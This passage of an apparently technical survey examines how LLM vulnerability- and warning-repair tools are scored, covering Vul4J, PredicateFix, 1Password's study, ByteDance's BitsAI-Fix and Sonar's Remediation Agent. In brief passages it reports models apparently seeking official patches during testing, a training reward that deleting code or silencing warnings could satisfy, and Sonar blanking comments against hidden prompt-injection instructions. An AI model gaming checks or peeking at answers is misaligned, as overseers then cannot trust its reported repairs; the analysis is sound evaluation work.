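Al-Maamari also gives each patch a Security Repair Score between 0 and 1. Let C be 1 if the patch compiles and P be 1 if it passes the exploit test, and let both be 0 otherwise. Let W be the number of warnings from the analyser Semgrep, before and after the patch. Then:

- security score S = P × (1 − min(W after / max(W before, 1), 1))
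- functionality score F = tests passed / tests passed with the developers' patch
- Security Repair Score = C × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × F)

Partial credit distinguishes a patch that breaks a program from one that leaves it working but vulnerable, whereas a plain success rate counts both as failures. The average functionality score was 0.832 and the average security score was 0.251, so the model was much better at preserving behaviour than at removing the vulnerability.

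The combined score is harder to interpret because returning the vulnerable code unchanged would earn about 0.5. That code compiles and passes nearly all its functional tests. The model's average was only slightly higher, at 0.542.

The score can also rank results in the wrong order, as Al-Maamari's figures for the six most common types of vulnerability show:

| Type | Patches | Repaired | Average score |
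|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 40 | 45% | 0.725 |
| XML files that make the program load other files | 25 | 40% | 0.516 |
| Access to restricted directories | 25 | 20% | 0.458 |
| Malicious scripts in web pages | 30 | 17% | 0.489 |
| Permissions | 20 | 15% | 0.573 |
| Input validation | 40 | 0% | 0.469 |

The model repaired none of the input-validation flaws and a fifth of the directory-access flaws, yet it scored higher on input validation. More of its input-validation patches compiled, and a patch that compiles can earn half a point for keeping the program working. A working but exploitable patch therefore scores 0.5 and one that does not compile scores 0, although a developer is much more likely to merge the exploitable patch.

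Only one patch scored between 0.8 and 1. Al-Maamari concludes that security repair is an "all-or-nothing" capability and that refining the prompt is unlikely to help. But the scoring formula nearly guarantees this gap in the scores, because a patch that fails the exploit test cannot score above 0.5, even if it blocks two of three routes to the flaw. Where a vulnerability has several exploit tests, an evaluator could report the share that pass. Most of the vulnerabilities that Garg and Degiovanni list have only one such test, but one has 15.

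The Semgrep term could also give a perfect repair a security score of 0 if the file has one unrelated warning before and after the repair. The scanner apparently had no effect on the scores here, because the average of 0.251 equals the share of patches that passed the exploit test (80 of 319).

### PredicateFix: gains of 27% to 69%, and what they are a share of

PredicateFix, a tool by Xiao and colleagues, helps a model by finding an example of safe code for the prompt. The researchers read the patches that had removed the warning but did not run exploits. They called a repair correct if it was complete, broke no existing functionality and introduced no new problem.

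An analyser's rule is built from yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, such as whether a line sets a certain configuration key. PredicateFix reverses one condition at a time and rescans the faulty code. If the warning disappears, that condition is relevant to the warning. The tool then searches clean projects for code that meets the condition, and keeps an example if reversing the condition there produces the same kind of warning. For Cassandra, this finds code from another project that sets the right key to a safe value. With that example, even the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote a correct patch.

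The first six rows below cover 117 vulnerabilities that CodeQL detects, and the last covers 399 warnings from GoInsight, a Go-language analyser that the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE uses internally. The gains in percentage points are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with PredicateFix | Warning gone with PredicateFix | Gain in points | Relative gain |
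|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 75 | 92 | 13.7 | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 66 | 84 | 14.5 | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 74 | 84 | 19.7 | 45.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 81 | 91 | 21.4 | 44.6% |
| Qwen2 | 46 | 73 | 85 | 23.1 | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 76 | 88 | 24.8 | 61.7% |
| ZTE's internal model (GoInsight) | 163 | 276 | Not reported | 28.3 | 69.3% |

A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting value, so a low start makes it larger. DeepSeek-V3's relative gain is more than twice GPT-4o's because it started with 12 fewer repairs, but with PredicateFix the two models repaired almost the same number of vulnerabilities, 76 and 75. Someone choosing a model to use with the tool needs the final counts, because the relative gains would be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best final count but only the fifth-largest relative gain in the table.

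Relative gains are also sensitive to rounding. An earlier version of the paper, *PredicateFix* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reported the GoInsight result as a rise from 40% to 69%, a relative gain of 72.5%. The relative gain calculated from the exact counts is 69.3%.

Some of PredicateFix's gain may come from retries, as with Abtahi and Azim's sequence of two models. PredicateFix first sends the baseline prompt, which has no example. If the warning remains, it tries up to four examples from each of its sources of code.

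Across the six models, PredicateFix cleared the CodeQL warning 524 times, but 79 of those patches (15%) were incorrect. This is a low estimate of how often a patch that clears the warning is still incorrect, because people reading a patch can also miss a remaining flaw. The set also included only vulnerabilities for which the developers' fix had silenced CodeQL, so the scanner was better suited to these cases than to vulnerabilities in general.

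### 1Password's study of patches for six complex vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* tested newer models on harder repairs in August 2026. It used six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. Each needed changes in several places to be fully repaired. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts. 1Password excluded 400 in which a model appeared to look for the official patch.

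A good patch had to close every known route to the vulnerability without wrongly changing what the application does or adding a new security problem. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% met this standard. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability but changed the application's behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile. Spring AI, a Java framework, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often disabled selected characters in the input, which stops the known attack but leaves the dangerous component open to other attacks. The correct repair replaces the component with a restricted version.

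The prompts varied in the quality of their advice, and there are two sets of figures for its effect:

| Advice about the cause or the repair | Good patches, on 1Password's page | "Fix-success rate", in August press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 31% | 65.0% |
| None | Not given | 50.4% |
| Wrong | 15% | 15.2% |

The second set comes from Underhill (2026), *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, and TechRadar's *Shock horror* also reports the 65% and 15.2%. The 65% most likely includes patches that closed the vulnerability but changed the application's behaviour, so it should not be compared with the overall 26%. The figures for wrong advice are puzzling, because a rate that includes those patches should normally be higher than one that excludes them. Perhaps wrong advice led to almost no such patches, or perhaps 1Password took its 15% from the broader measure.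 If it did, the fall from 31% to 15% compares two different measures.

The overall 26% also depends on the mix of prompts. 1Password used nine for each vulnerability, some of them deliberately misleading. The thousands of attempts covered only six vulnerabilities, so they provide little information about other software.

The grading is another weakness. According to *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique by flyingpenguin, the full paper reports that the two tested models graded the patches and agreed with human review only 65.9% of the time. The critique also says that the graders caught 24 of 248 Linux patches that contained a known bug. Errors on this scale make the exact percentages doubtful, but they probably do not explain the whole difference between 65% and 15%.

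1Password has since added a note about criticism of the study's constraints. The study used default settings, cost limits and sometimes incorrect advice to imitate a developer's working conditions. In the note, 1Password acknowledges that these choices "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce" and asks whether stronger checking would change the results.

1Password has an interest in the subject because it sells security software, and its research page shows the study's main figures beside links to product demonstrations. The study did not test a 1Password product, so the conflict of interest is less direct than in Wynter's study of CodeAssure, but alarming findings still bring a security company attention. In its favour, 1Password released all the patches and the software that graded them.

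### Results from newer models

Vul4J and PredicateFix scores from older models are not a reliable guide to what current models can do. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares results from 2025 and 2026 on the same 63 crashes, which came from vulnerabilities planted in 24 open-source projects for a US government competition. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 33 of them correctly (52%). In February 2026, the best combinations of agent and model repaired about 45 (71%). The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro.

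The agents had up to three attempts at each crash and saw the error output after a failure. 1Password chose vulnerabilities with complex repairs, whereas Team Atlanta did not select for difficulty. The gap between 71% and 26% therefore does not show that the later models in 1Password's study were worse.

Even these figures are dated. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that 1Password had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the companies promote as much stronger in security work. Newer models have since been released.

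As of February, patches from better models still needed review. Each patch had to compile, pass the project's tests and run without crashing on the input that had caused the original crash. Team Atlanta then read the patches that passed and found 20% to 40% were wrong, depending on the agent and model. The most common fault among the 145 wrong patches was a change to the program's normal behaviour (55 cases), followed by stopping the crash without repairing its cause (38). In one case, a variable pointed to memory that was no longer valid, and agents reset it where the program crashed instead of where the program should have set it.

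Team Atlanta also had GPT-5.3 Codex choose among patches that had passed every automatic check. When it had three candidates from different agents, its choices were correct at least as often as the best single agent's patches. Adding more candidates did not reliably help.

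## Repair tools in use at ByteDance and Sonar: what developers accept

A company that runs a repair tool on its own code, or on its customers' code, can see whether developers keep the repairs. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and SonarSource (also called Sonar) have both described such tools of their own in papers. ByteDance's paper also explains how the company trained its model, using a reward that has much the same weaknesses as the evaluations that count how many warnings disappear.

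### How ByteDance's tool works

*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that repairs warnings in merge requests, ByteDance's name for pull requests. A script extracts the function that contains the warning and the definitions of everything it refers to directly. A model then writes a patch as the text to find and its replacement, a format that still works if line numbers change. The tool applies the patch and scans the code again. If the warning is still there, the model can try again, up to three times by default. Developers see only the patches that pass the re-scan.

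Unlike CodeCureAgent's model, this one cannot search the code or choose its own next step. Li and colleagues preferred a fixed sequence of steps because an agent would have been too slow and expensive for so many warnings. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that is now old, and trained it further on ByteDance's own code.

By August 2025, developers had adopted repairs for more than 12,000 warnings. The more than 5,000 developers who had taken part averaged about two repairs each. In a typical recent week, about 1,000 developers adopted more than 2,000 repairs.

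### Two figures of about 85%

ByteDance's headline accuracy of about 85% matches two measurements in the paper. The first is fix accuracy, the share of patches that compile and pass the original scan. The trained model scored 84.68% on 2,271 Go test samples.

| Model | Fix accuracy | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before training | 53.76% | 10.00% |
| The same model, trained on example repairs | 65.48% | 9.25% |
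| The same model, trained with rewards | 84.68% | 1.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025), without special training | 73.23% | 12.15% |

This is a rate of plausible fixes, because nobody ran the projects' tests or read the patches. The test set covers 198 kinds of warning with at most 15 samples of each, so rare kinds have extra weight, as in the CodeCureAgent sample.

In the second measurement, senior engineers judged repairs of real warnings by hand. The share they found correct rose from 73.70% to 84.80% over several weeks of retraining before the full launch in May 2025. Li and colleagues do not report how many repairs the engineers judged or what standard they used.

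The two figures are almost equal, but they do not confirm each other. If the engineers judged only patches that the tool had offered to developers, every patch they judged had already passed a re-scan. About 15% of the patches that passed would then have been wrong, and fewer than 85% of all warnings would have received a correct repair.

### Why clicks missed real use

At first, ByteDance measured acceptance by counting clicks on an "Adopt" button beside each suggestion. Developers rarely clicked it. Most preferred to change the code in their own editor and submit the result, so a developer could use a suggestion without being counted.

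Li and colleagues therefore began comparing each suggested patch with the changes that the developer later submitted. A suggestion counts as adopted only if the developer's changes contain the whole patch. Any deviation or partial overlap counts as a rejection. (The introduction to the paper instead mentions textual and semantic similarity, which would be a looser test.)

The strict test misses suggestions that developers edit. One of the paper's examples concerns Go code that assumes a value has a certain type and crashes if it does not. A simplified version looks like this:

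```go
ctx := eventCtx.(*ShipmentContext)     // warning: crashes on any other type

// suggested repair
ctx, ok := eventCtx.(*ShipmentContext)
if !ok {
    return fmt.Errorf("unexpected type %T", eventCtx)
}
```

If the developer copies the repair but replaces the third line with `return errBadContext`, an error the project already defines, the suggestion counts as rejected even though three of the four new lines come from the tool.

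The test can also credit the tool with repairs that developers wrote themselves. Almost everyone fixes an unused-import warning by deleting the import, so the tool's patch will match the developer's even if the developer never saw it. ByteDance could estimate how often this happens by generating suggestions for some merge requests, hiding them from developers, and counting how many match. The paper does not describe such a comparison.

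A match shows only that the developer submitted the same code, perhaps after just a glance. The repair might not work, and the developer might undo it a week later.

### A looser measure from ByteDance's review tool

ByteDance had already measured adoption another way. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that comments on problems in new code. Its "Outdated Rate" is the share of comments seen by developers where someone later changed at least one of the lines commented on. For Go, the rate reached 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for comments by human reviewers.

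Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have changed the line for another reason. The measure would count the edited type check above as a success, but it would also count an unrelated change to the same line. A team could report both this loose measure and the strict one, since the true rate of use probably lies between them.

Adoption also depends on what developers care about. The tool's precision peaked at 75% in manual review, far above the share of comments that led to a code change. Once, the tool correctly flagged an unexplained number, 100, but the developer marked the comment as unhelpful. Developers changed the code after 41% of comments about data formats and conversions, but after only 6% of those about variable naming conventions. A low adoption rate can therefore mean that the repairs are bad or that the warnings are unimportant to developers.

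Removing comments that developers usually ignore raises the Outdated Rate, even if the remaining comments are no better. The rate had been at about 20% for several weeks when Sun and colleagues began removing rules with low precision or a low Outdated Rate, and it then climbed to 26.7%. Developers may benefit from seeing fewer useless comments, but the increase does not show that the model improved.

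### The training reward and F-beta

ByteDance trained the repair model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a script gives each a reward. The reward has three parts:

- 0.3 if the patched code compiles;
- up to 0.7 for correctness, but only if it compiles;
- minus 0.1 for each patch that has the wrong format, cannot be applied or is redundant.

Correctness has two definitions. About 16,000 of the 20,000 training samples had no developer's patch to compare with, so the model got the full 0.7 if the warning disappeared. The other 4,000 came from developers' feedback and had a reference patch, so the model got 0.7 times an F-beta score, which measures the overlap between its patch and the reference.

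F-beta is a version of F1 that can give precision and recall different weights:

- F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of the model's edits that are also in the developer's patch, and recall is the share of the developer's edits that the model reproduced. The formula gives F1 when β = 1 and puts more weight on recall as β increases. Li and colleagues do not state their β, but they take the measure from *SoRFT* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which used β = 3 to train models to resolve reported bugs.

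The table shows four possible patches and their overlap with the developer's patch, counted in lines. This assumes that the developer's patch has four new lines and that all four possible patches compile and have the right format. The second patch is the type check above, with the developer's edited version as the reference.

| Model's patch | Precision | Recall | F1 | F-beta (β = 3) | Reward (β = 3) |
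|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines, both in the developer's patch | 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 52.6% | 0.668 |
| Four lines, three in the developer's patch | 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.825 |
| Eight lines, including all four of the developer's | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 0.936 |
| A valid repair with no lines in common | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.300 |

For the eight-line patch, the calculation is 10 × 0.5 × 1 / (9 × 0.5 + 1) = 5/5.5, or 90.9%. The first and third patches have the same F1, but with β = 3 the longer one scores much higher. A model trained this way would lose only 0.064 of its reward for writing twice as many lines as necessary. If ByteDance also used β = 3, this part of the reward would conflict with the company's stated aim of small, unobtrusive repairs.

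The valid repair in the last row scores 0.3, the same as a patch that compiles but does nothing useful. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because a reported bug often has more than one correct fix. They suggest running tests as a fairer check.

The reward still has to include precision. When Ma and colleagues gave full marks for any answer with at least one correct element, the model learned to reason less and write longer answers, which were more likely to include something correct.

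### A reward for passing the tools

Li and colleagues concede that rewarding compilation and a clean scan by the analyser, or lint tool, favours "modifications that pass compilation and lint tool scanning rather than truly correct fixes". They say they added developers' patches to the training data for this reason, but those patches make up only a fifth of it.

As with any re-scan, a patch that deletes the flagged code or silences the warning can earn full marks. For the samples without a developer's patch, compiling was also an easier test than usual. To avoid building whole projects, ByteDance extracted only the code each sample needed and had a language model write stand-ins for external packages, so a patch that passes may not compile with the real packages.

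Fix accuracy uses the same two checks as the reward used to train ByteDance's model. DeepSeek-R1 was not trained with this reward, so the 11-percentage-point lead of ByteDance's model partly reflects training on those checks. The engineers' judgements are better evidence of correct repairs, but they cover only ByteDance's model.

The measure of redundancy has a similar problem. A patch counts as redundant if it has more search-and-replace blocks than there were warnings. Adding the penalty for extra blocks cut redundant patches from 7.62% to 1.72%, while accuracy barely changed (84.02% and 84.68%). But a model can avoid the penalty by putting all its edits into one large block, and a repair that needs edits in two places to fix one warning counts as redundant. Edit-level precision would measure needless edits more directly.

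One developer rejected a patch because it made extra changes that the scan had missed. The warning concerned a number that might be too large for the type that stored it. The model's repair used a suitable function to read the number, but it also reworded an error message and added return statements. ByteDance then restricted edits to the places involved in the warning.

### Sonar's Remediation Agent and its plausible patches

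Sonar has the advantage of owning the analyser that checks its repairs. In early 2025 it acquired AutoCodeRover, a repair agent developed at the National University of Singapore, and adapted it to SonarQube's warnings. Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting SonarQube Remediation Agent in *AutoCodeRover*.

The agent starts when a pull request fails its quality gate, a set of conditions such as "no new severe warnings". It first groups the warnings by function, class or file, so that the model doesn't have to read the same code repeatedly. A warning that involves several places in the code, such as one about user input that travels through the program to a database query, gets its own group. The agent writes a patch for each group, merges the patches and scans the code again. If warnings remain, it repeats the process, up to a fixed number of rounds.

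Mirchev and colleagues call a patch plausible if it keeps the file's syntax valid, introduces no regressions and resolves at least one warning in its group. This is a sensible rule for deciding which patches to merge, since the next round can address the remaining warnings, but the share of groups with a plausible patch would be a poor success rate. A patch that removes one of a function's eight warnings is plausible, so an agent could produce plausible patches for every group and still leave most of the warnings in place.

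The definition is also weaker than the one used for CodeCureAgent, which requires the project to build and pass its tests. Sonar's agent leaves those checks to the customer's systems. According to Sonar's *Get pull request fix suggestions*, if the build or tests fail on the agent's pull request, the agent reads the logs and tries up to three times to repair the failure. This works only for projects that use GitHub's automation service.

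### A new warning that is not a regression

A sound repair can trigger a new warning. Mirchev and colleagues give an example in Java, simplified here:

```java
// 1. original: warning, standard output used for logging
System.out.println("Report: " + buildReport());

// 2. first repair: new warning, the argument requires evaluation
LOG.debug("Report: {}", buildReport());

// 3. second repair: no warning
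if (LOG.isDebugEnabled())
    LOG.debug("Report: {}", buildReport());
```

The first rule requires programs to log messages through a logging library. The first repair does this, but another rule then applies. Java runs `buildReport()` before it calls `LOG.debug`, so the program spends time building the report even when debug messages are turned off. The second repair checks that setting before it runs `buildReport()`.

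Mirchev and colleagues call the new warning a follow-on issue. The original line also ran `buildReport()` every time, so the first repair did not make the code slower. The analyser did not flag the call before the repair because its rule on logging arguments applies only to lines that use the logging library. In a regression, by contrast, an incorrect patch breaks something that worked before.

The three ways of counting give different results for the first repair. It succeeds if the test is whether the target warning is gone. The net reduction is zero because a new warning replaced the old one. The repair fails under a rule that forbids any new warning. An agent that stopped there would have discarded a useful first repair, whereas Sonar's agent continues to the second. An evaluator should score the final revision and record follow-on warnings separately from regressions.

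A re-scan alone can't make that distinction, because both appear as new warnings. Someone has to judge whether the old code already had the problem. The scan is also not enough to check the final version in the example, where `buildReport()` no longer runs when debug messages are off. Skipping the call is harmless if it only produces text, but not if it also saves something that the rest of the program needs.

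### Why it is hard to follow a warning between scans

An evaluator has to know that a warning is new before judging whether it is a regression. SonarQube matches warnings using clues such as a line's content and number, which can fail when a model edits the code.

Suppose a model adds an import at the top of a file and rewrites a flagged line without removing the fault, so both the line's number and its content change. Unless Sonar's method detects that the surrounding block has moved, it will mark the old warning as fixed and report a new one. The failed repair then appears as one success and one regression, although the net reduction in warnings is correctly zero.

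Users have seen such errors without any repair tool. In the forum thread *Sonar Issues are fixed without being fixed by developer*, someone using the old version 6.7.5 describes adding lines to a file, which moved a warning from line 236 to line 238. SonarQube closed the old warning as fixed and opened an identical one. Identical lines cause another problem. In *Blocker bug is reported as new code in Java*, a developer had inserted code that broke a rule in the same way as older code further down. SonarQube matched the inserted line to an old warning, which shifted the other matches and made an old warning look new.

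Such a mistake does little harm when the goal is to find faults, because a developer still sees the warning. Mirchev and colleagues point out that it matters more for repair, where they need to know whether the agent caused a regression or only failed to fix the warning. They discussed the problem with SonarQube's developers but report neither a solution nor an error rate. Evaluators who publish separate counts of repaired and new warnings should check a sample of the matches by hand.

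### Excluded rules and the missing acceptance rate

Sonar's agent does not attempt every warning. Mirchev and colleagues exclude the two SonarQube rules that flag comments containing "TODO" or "FIXME", which usually mark unfinished work. An attacker could hide instructions to the model in a comment, so the agent replaces the text of every comment with a meaningless placeholder before the model reads the file. The model therefore can't see what work a TODO or FIXME comment describes.

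Sonar also excludes some rules for each language because they are too complex for automatic repair, and the excluded rules differ between its products. AI CodeFix, a simpler Sonar tool that suggests one repair at a time, does accept the rule on TODO comments, according to a list of C# rules in the forum thread *AI CodeFix for C/C++*. Success rates for the two tools would therefore have different denominators even on the same project.

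According to Sonar's *Remediation Agent*, the agent also shows developers a repair only if a re-scan confirms that it removes the original warning and adds no new one. For pull requests on GitHub, Sonar's summary of the run shows how many of the warnings found have a repair ready and lists those that need a manual one. Suppose a pull request has 20 warnings, of which five come from excluded rules. The agent finds passing repairs for 12 of the other 15, and the developer accepts nine.

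| Denominator | Warnings | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs shown to the developer | 12 | 75% |
| Warnings the agent may attempt | 15 | 60% |
| All warnings | 20 | 45% |

The first rate is patch-level precision as judged by the developer, and the last is the corresponding recall if all 20 warnings need a repair. Excluding more rules can raise the middle rate without any additional repairs.

Mirchev and colleagues don't publish any of these rates or an overall success rate. Their evidence from customers is a few comments. One unnamed company reported that the agent had reduced its technical debt (the work needed to clean up existing code) by about 1,250 hours, or 4%, and a developer there called the agent "really good". The hours are probably SonarQube's estimates of repair time for the warnings that disappeared, not measured time. The customers had agreed to test the product, and Sonar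 staff co-wrote the paper.

Sonar should be able to calculate an acceptance rate. In the version described in the paper, its software commits the repairs that developers accept, and developers can rate each one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under Sonar's terms for the agent, every suggestion shown counts against the customer's allowance, accepted or not, so the company also has to know how many it has shown. ByteDance has published the number of adopted repairs, 12,000, but not the number offered, so developers could have adopted most of the tool's suggestions or a small fraction of them.

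## Comparing models across bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells

A model's overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of warnings it receives. By Abtahi and Azim's counts, GPT-3.5 Turbo removed 50.0% of the bugs, 96.7% of the vulnerabilities and 50.9% of the code smells in the EIS project. Code smells made up 96% of the warnings, so the overall rate of 51.2% was almost the same as the rate for code smells.

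### Averaging over warnings, categories or rules

The 51.2% is a pooled rate, calculated from all 7,599 warnings, of which 3,894 were removed. A team with a similar mix of warnings can use this figure to estimate how much shorter its list will get.

The mean over categories is (50.0 + 96.7 + 50.9) / 3, or 65.9%. It suits a team that cares equally about the three categories, however many warnings each contains. But a few warnings can change it a lot. Each vulnerability in EIS counts as much as about 120 code smells, so ten more failures on vulnerabilities would have lowered the mean by 5.5 points and the pooled rate by only 0.1 points.

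A mean over rules gives every rule the same weight, so it estimates how well a model handles a typical rule, not a typical warning. Abtahi and Azim don't publish counts by rule, but the original results for Sorald show how much the two can differ. Sorald's success rate across all warnings was 48%, mostly because it nearly always failed on the rule about unclosed resources, which accounted for 44% of the warnings. Its combined rate on the other nine rules was 84%. If it did equally well on each of those nine, its mean over rules was 76%.

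An evaluator can estimate this mean from very few warnings per rule if there are many rules. Joos and colleagues' manual sample had one warning from each of 291 rules, which is enough to estimate the mean but not the rate on any single rule.

SonarQube's severities don't form a common scale, so they are a poor basis for weighting warnings of different types. SonarSource rates a bug by whether it could crash the program or corrupt stored data, and a vulnerability by the damage an attacker could do. It gives security hotspots no severity.

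### Winning every category and losing overall

Suppose that two models have these results:

| | Code smells | Bugs | Overall | Mean over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 890 of 1,100 (80.9%) | 62.5% |
| Model Y | 90 of 100 (90%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 590 of 1,100 (53.6%) | 70.0% |

Model Y has a higher repair rate than Model X in both categories, but its overall rate is 27 points lower. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because bugs are harder for both models to repair and made up 91% of Y's warnings but only 9% of X's.

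The reversal can happen only if the models had different mixes of bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells. A model's overall rate is the average of its category rates, weighted by each category's share of the warnings. If those shares are the same for both models, the model with the higher rate in every category also has the higher overall rate.

If the models were tested on different mixes of warnings, an evaluator can recalculate both overall repair rates for a common mix. With 1,000 code smells and 100 bugs, Y would repair 86.4% of the warnings and X would repair 80.9%. With 100 code smells and 1,000 bugs, the rates would be 53.6% for Y and 44.1% for X. This corrects for differences in the mix of categories, but not for differences in the mix of rules within each category. If X's code smells were mostly commented-out code and Y's were mostly overly complex methods, the paradox could occur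 again within the code smell category.

Models can be scored on different warnings even when a study starts them all with the same set. One model may time out, decline some warnings or break files that the evaluator then excludes, or it may receive only the warnings another model left unresolved. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) shows a mild case, in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had to find and then fix 56 confirmed security issues. GPT-5 detected 44 and fixed all of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45 and fixed 43. They fixed 100% and 96% of the issues they each detected, but 79% and 77% of all 56, a difference of one issue.

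Testing two models on the same warnings doesn't show which is better overall if each is better at a different category. On EIS, a one-percentage-point lead on code smells amounts to 73 warnings, more than all 61 vulnerabilities. A model with that lead could repair no vulnerabilities and still have a higher pooled rate than a model that repaired all of them, if the two were equally good at bugs. In such cases, the evaluator has to report the categories separately and let readers choose the weights.

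### Perfect scores on small categories

Rates for small categories are very uncertain, and a score of 100% can hide this. If a model repairs k of n warnings and p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval is:

- (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + 3.84).

| Perfect score on EIS | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
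| 2 of 2 vulnerabilities left for GPT-4o | 34% |
| 30 of 30 warnings in one category, GPT-4o in the side test | 89% |
| 61 of 61 vulnerabilities, both models in sequence | 94% |
| 234 of 234 bugs, both models in sequence | 98% |

A model that repairs two warnings out of two might therefore repair only about a third of similar warnings. A category needs at least 73 warnings for a perfect score to put the lower end of the interval at 95%. CodeCureAgent's sample of 1,000 warnings contained only 12 vulnerabilities, so even a perfect score on those would have put the lower end at 76%.

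The interval is about similar warnings elsewhere. For EIS itself, the scan found no vulnerabilities left, and there is nothing to estimate.

In the side test on the same warnings, GPT-3.5 Turbo resolved 26 of 30 bugs, with an interval of 70% to 95%, and GPT-4o resolved all 30, with an interval of 89% to 100%. In a paired test, the four bugs that only GPT-4o resolved are weak evidence of a difference between the models (p = 0.125). Across all 90 warnings, the models differed on seven, each time in GPT-4o's favour (p = 0.016).

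A study that tests many models on many categories will also find some differences by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 45 comparisons across three categories. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about two of them would look significant even if all six models were equally good.

### Why 1,000 warnings can be worth 20

These calculations treat warnings as independent, which is too optimistic when many come from the same rule or file. A model that can repair one unused import can probably repair the next 200. If a model has to return a whole file and its output stops halfway, it may fail on every warning in that file.

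A standard approximation for the effective number of warnings is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total, m is the number per rule or file, and ρ is how strongly results within the same rule or file agree. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose a test has 1,000 warnings, 100 from each of ten rules, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20. It would still be about 20 with ten times as many warnings from the same rules, but adding new rules would raise it. The evaluator should therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole rules or files, as Wynter did with pull requests.

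The tool in *Automated Code Repair for C/C++ Static Analysis Alerts* (2025), which does not use a language model, repaired 8,718 of 9,234 warnings (94.4%) from one analyser. The Wilson interval is narrow, from 93.9% to 94.9%. But all the warnings came from one codebase, and the tool can repair only three kinds of flaw, so its success rate on other code is much less certain than the interval implies. Across two codebases and two analysers, the paper reports an average of over 80% for two kinds of flaw, a figure that includes warnings the tool dismissed as false positives.

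### What the category labels depend on

The analyser assigns the labels "bug" and "vulnerability", and two teams using the same version of SonarQube can get different labels if they run it in different modes. SonarQube Server 2026.5 has two modes, according to Sonar's *Changing instance modes*. In Standard Experience, each rule has a single type, based on the quality it affects most. In Multi-Quality Rule mode, a rule can affect security, reliability and maintainability at once, with a separate severity for each.

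For example, one rule is that the arguments in long installation commands in Docker configuration files should be sorted. A violation is a minor code smell in Standard Experience, but in Multi-Quality Rule mode it affects maintainability at medium severity, and reliability and security at low severity. A model that sorts the arguments in 50 such files would therefore be credited with 50 successful security repairs in Multi-Quality Rule mode and none in Standard Experience.

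A reply in the forum thread *Multiple Software Qualities per Rule?* gives an example of a more substantial overlap. Reading memory outside the permitted range can crash a program and also expose private data. It is still one warning, so the category totals can add up to more than the number of warnings. An evaluator who pools categories in Multi-Quality Rule mode has to avoid counting the same repair twice. According to Sonar, new servers use this mode by default, while those upgraded from version 10.1 or earlier start in Standard Experience.

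Sonar's *Security-related rules* page still lists security hotspots as a fourth type in version 2026.5, although that version's release notes describe turning them into other types.

Upgrading the analyser between the scan and the re-scan can distort the results. According to Sonar, when a rule's classification changes, old warnings keep their type in Standard Experience, but in Multi-Quality Rule mode they take on the new classification at the next analysis. The number of security warnings could therefore fall at the re-scan without any repairs. An upgrade can also add rules. In the old forum thread *Active Rule Count Increased After SonarQube Update*, a company's active rules rose from 212 to 291 when it moved from version 7.6 to 7.8. A re-scan with 79 extra rules would make a model appear to have introduced faults that were already there.

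Studies also check repairs in different ways for different categories. Of Al-Maamari's 319 vulnerability patches, 87% compiled, 35% compiled and passed the test suite, and 25% did both and blocked the exploit. The success rate therefore depends on which checks a study requires. If a study checks vulnerability repairs by running exploits and code smell repairs by re-scanning the code, a lower success rate for vulnerabilities may reflect the stricter check.

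The share of warnings that need a repair also differs by type. SonarSource's target is for more than 80% of vulnerability warnings to be true positives. If an analyser only just met that target, a model that repaired every true positive and left the false positives alone would remove little more than 80% of the warnings. For hotspots, SonarSource expects developers to quickly mark more than 80% as reviewed, which suggests that few need a change.

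Grouping warnings by what the repair requires may explain more than grouping them by the analyser's labels. *Fixed or Deleted?* separates defects that are visible in the code from those that break an unwritten or project-specific rule. Working alone, each of the three Claude models repaired visible defects in 14 or 15 of 15 runs, so the smallest model did about as well as the largest. Even Fable 5.1, however, mostly failed on architecture rules. CodeCureAgent's results showed that it is also useful to separate one-line repairs from those that span several files.

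### The Static Repair Success Rate

Patcas and Motogna (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2026) compared six models on SonarQube warnings, using the same prompting method for each. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Newer versions have since replaced all six. Each model rewrote the functions that contained warnings, and the researchers put the new functions into the source code and rescanned it.

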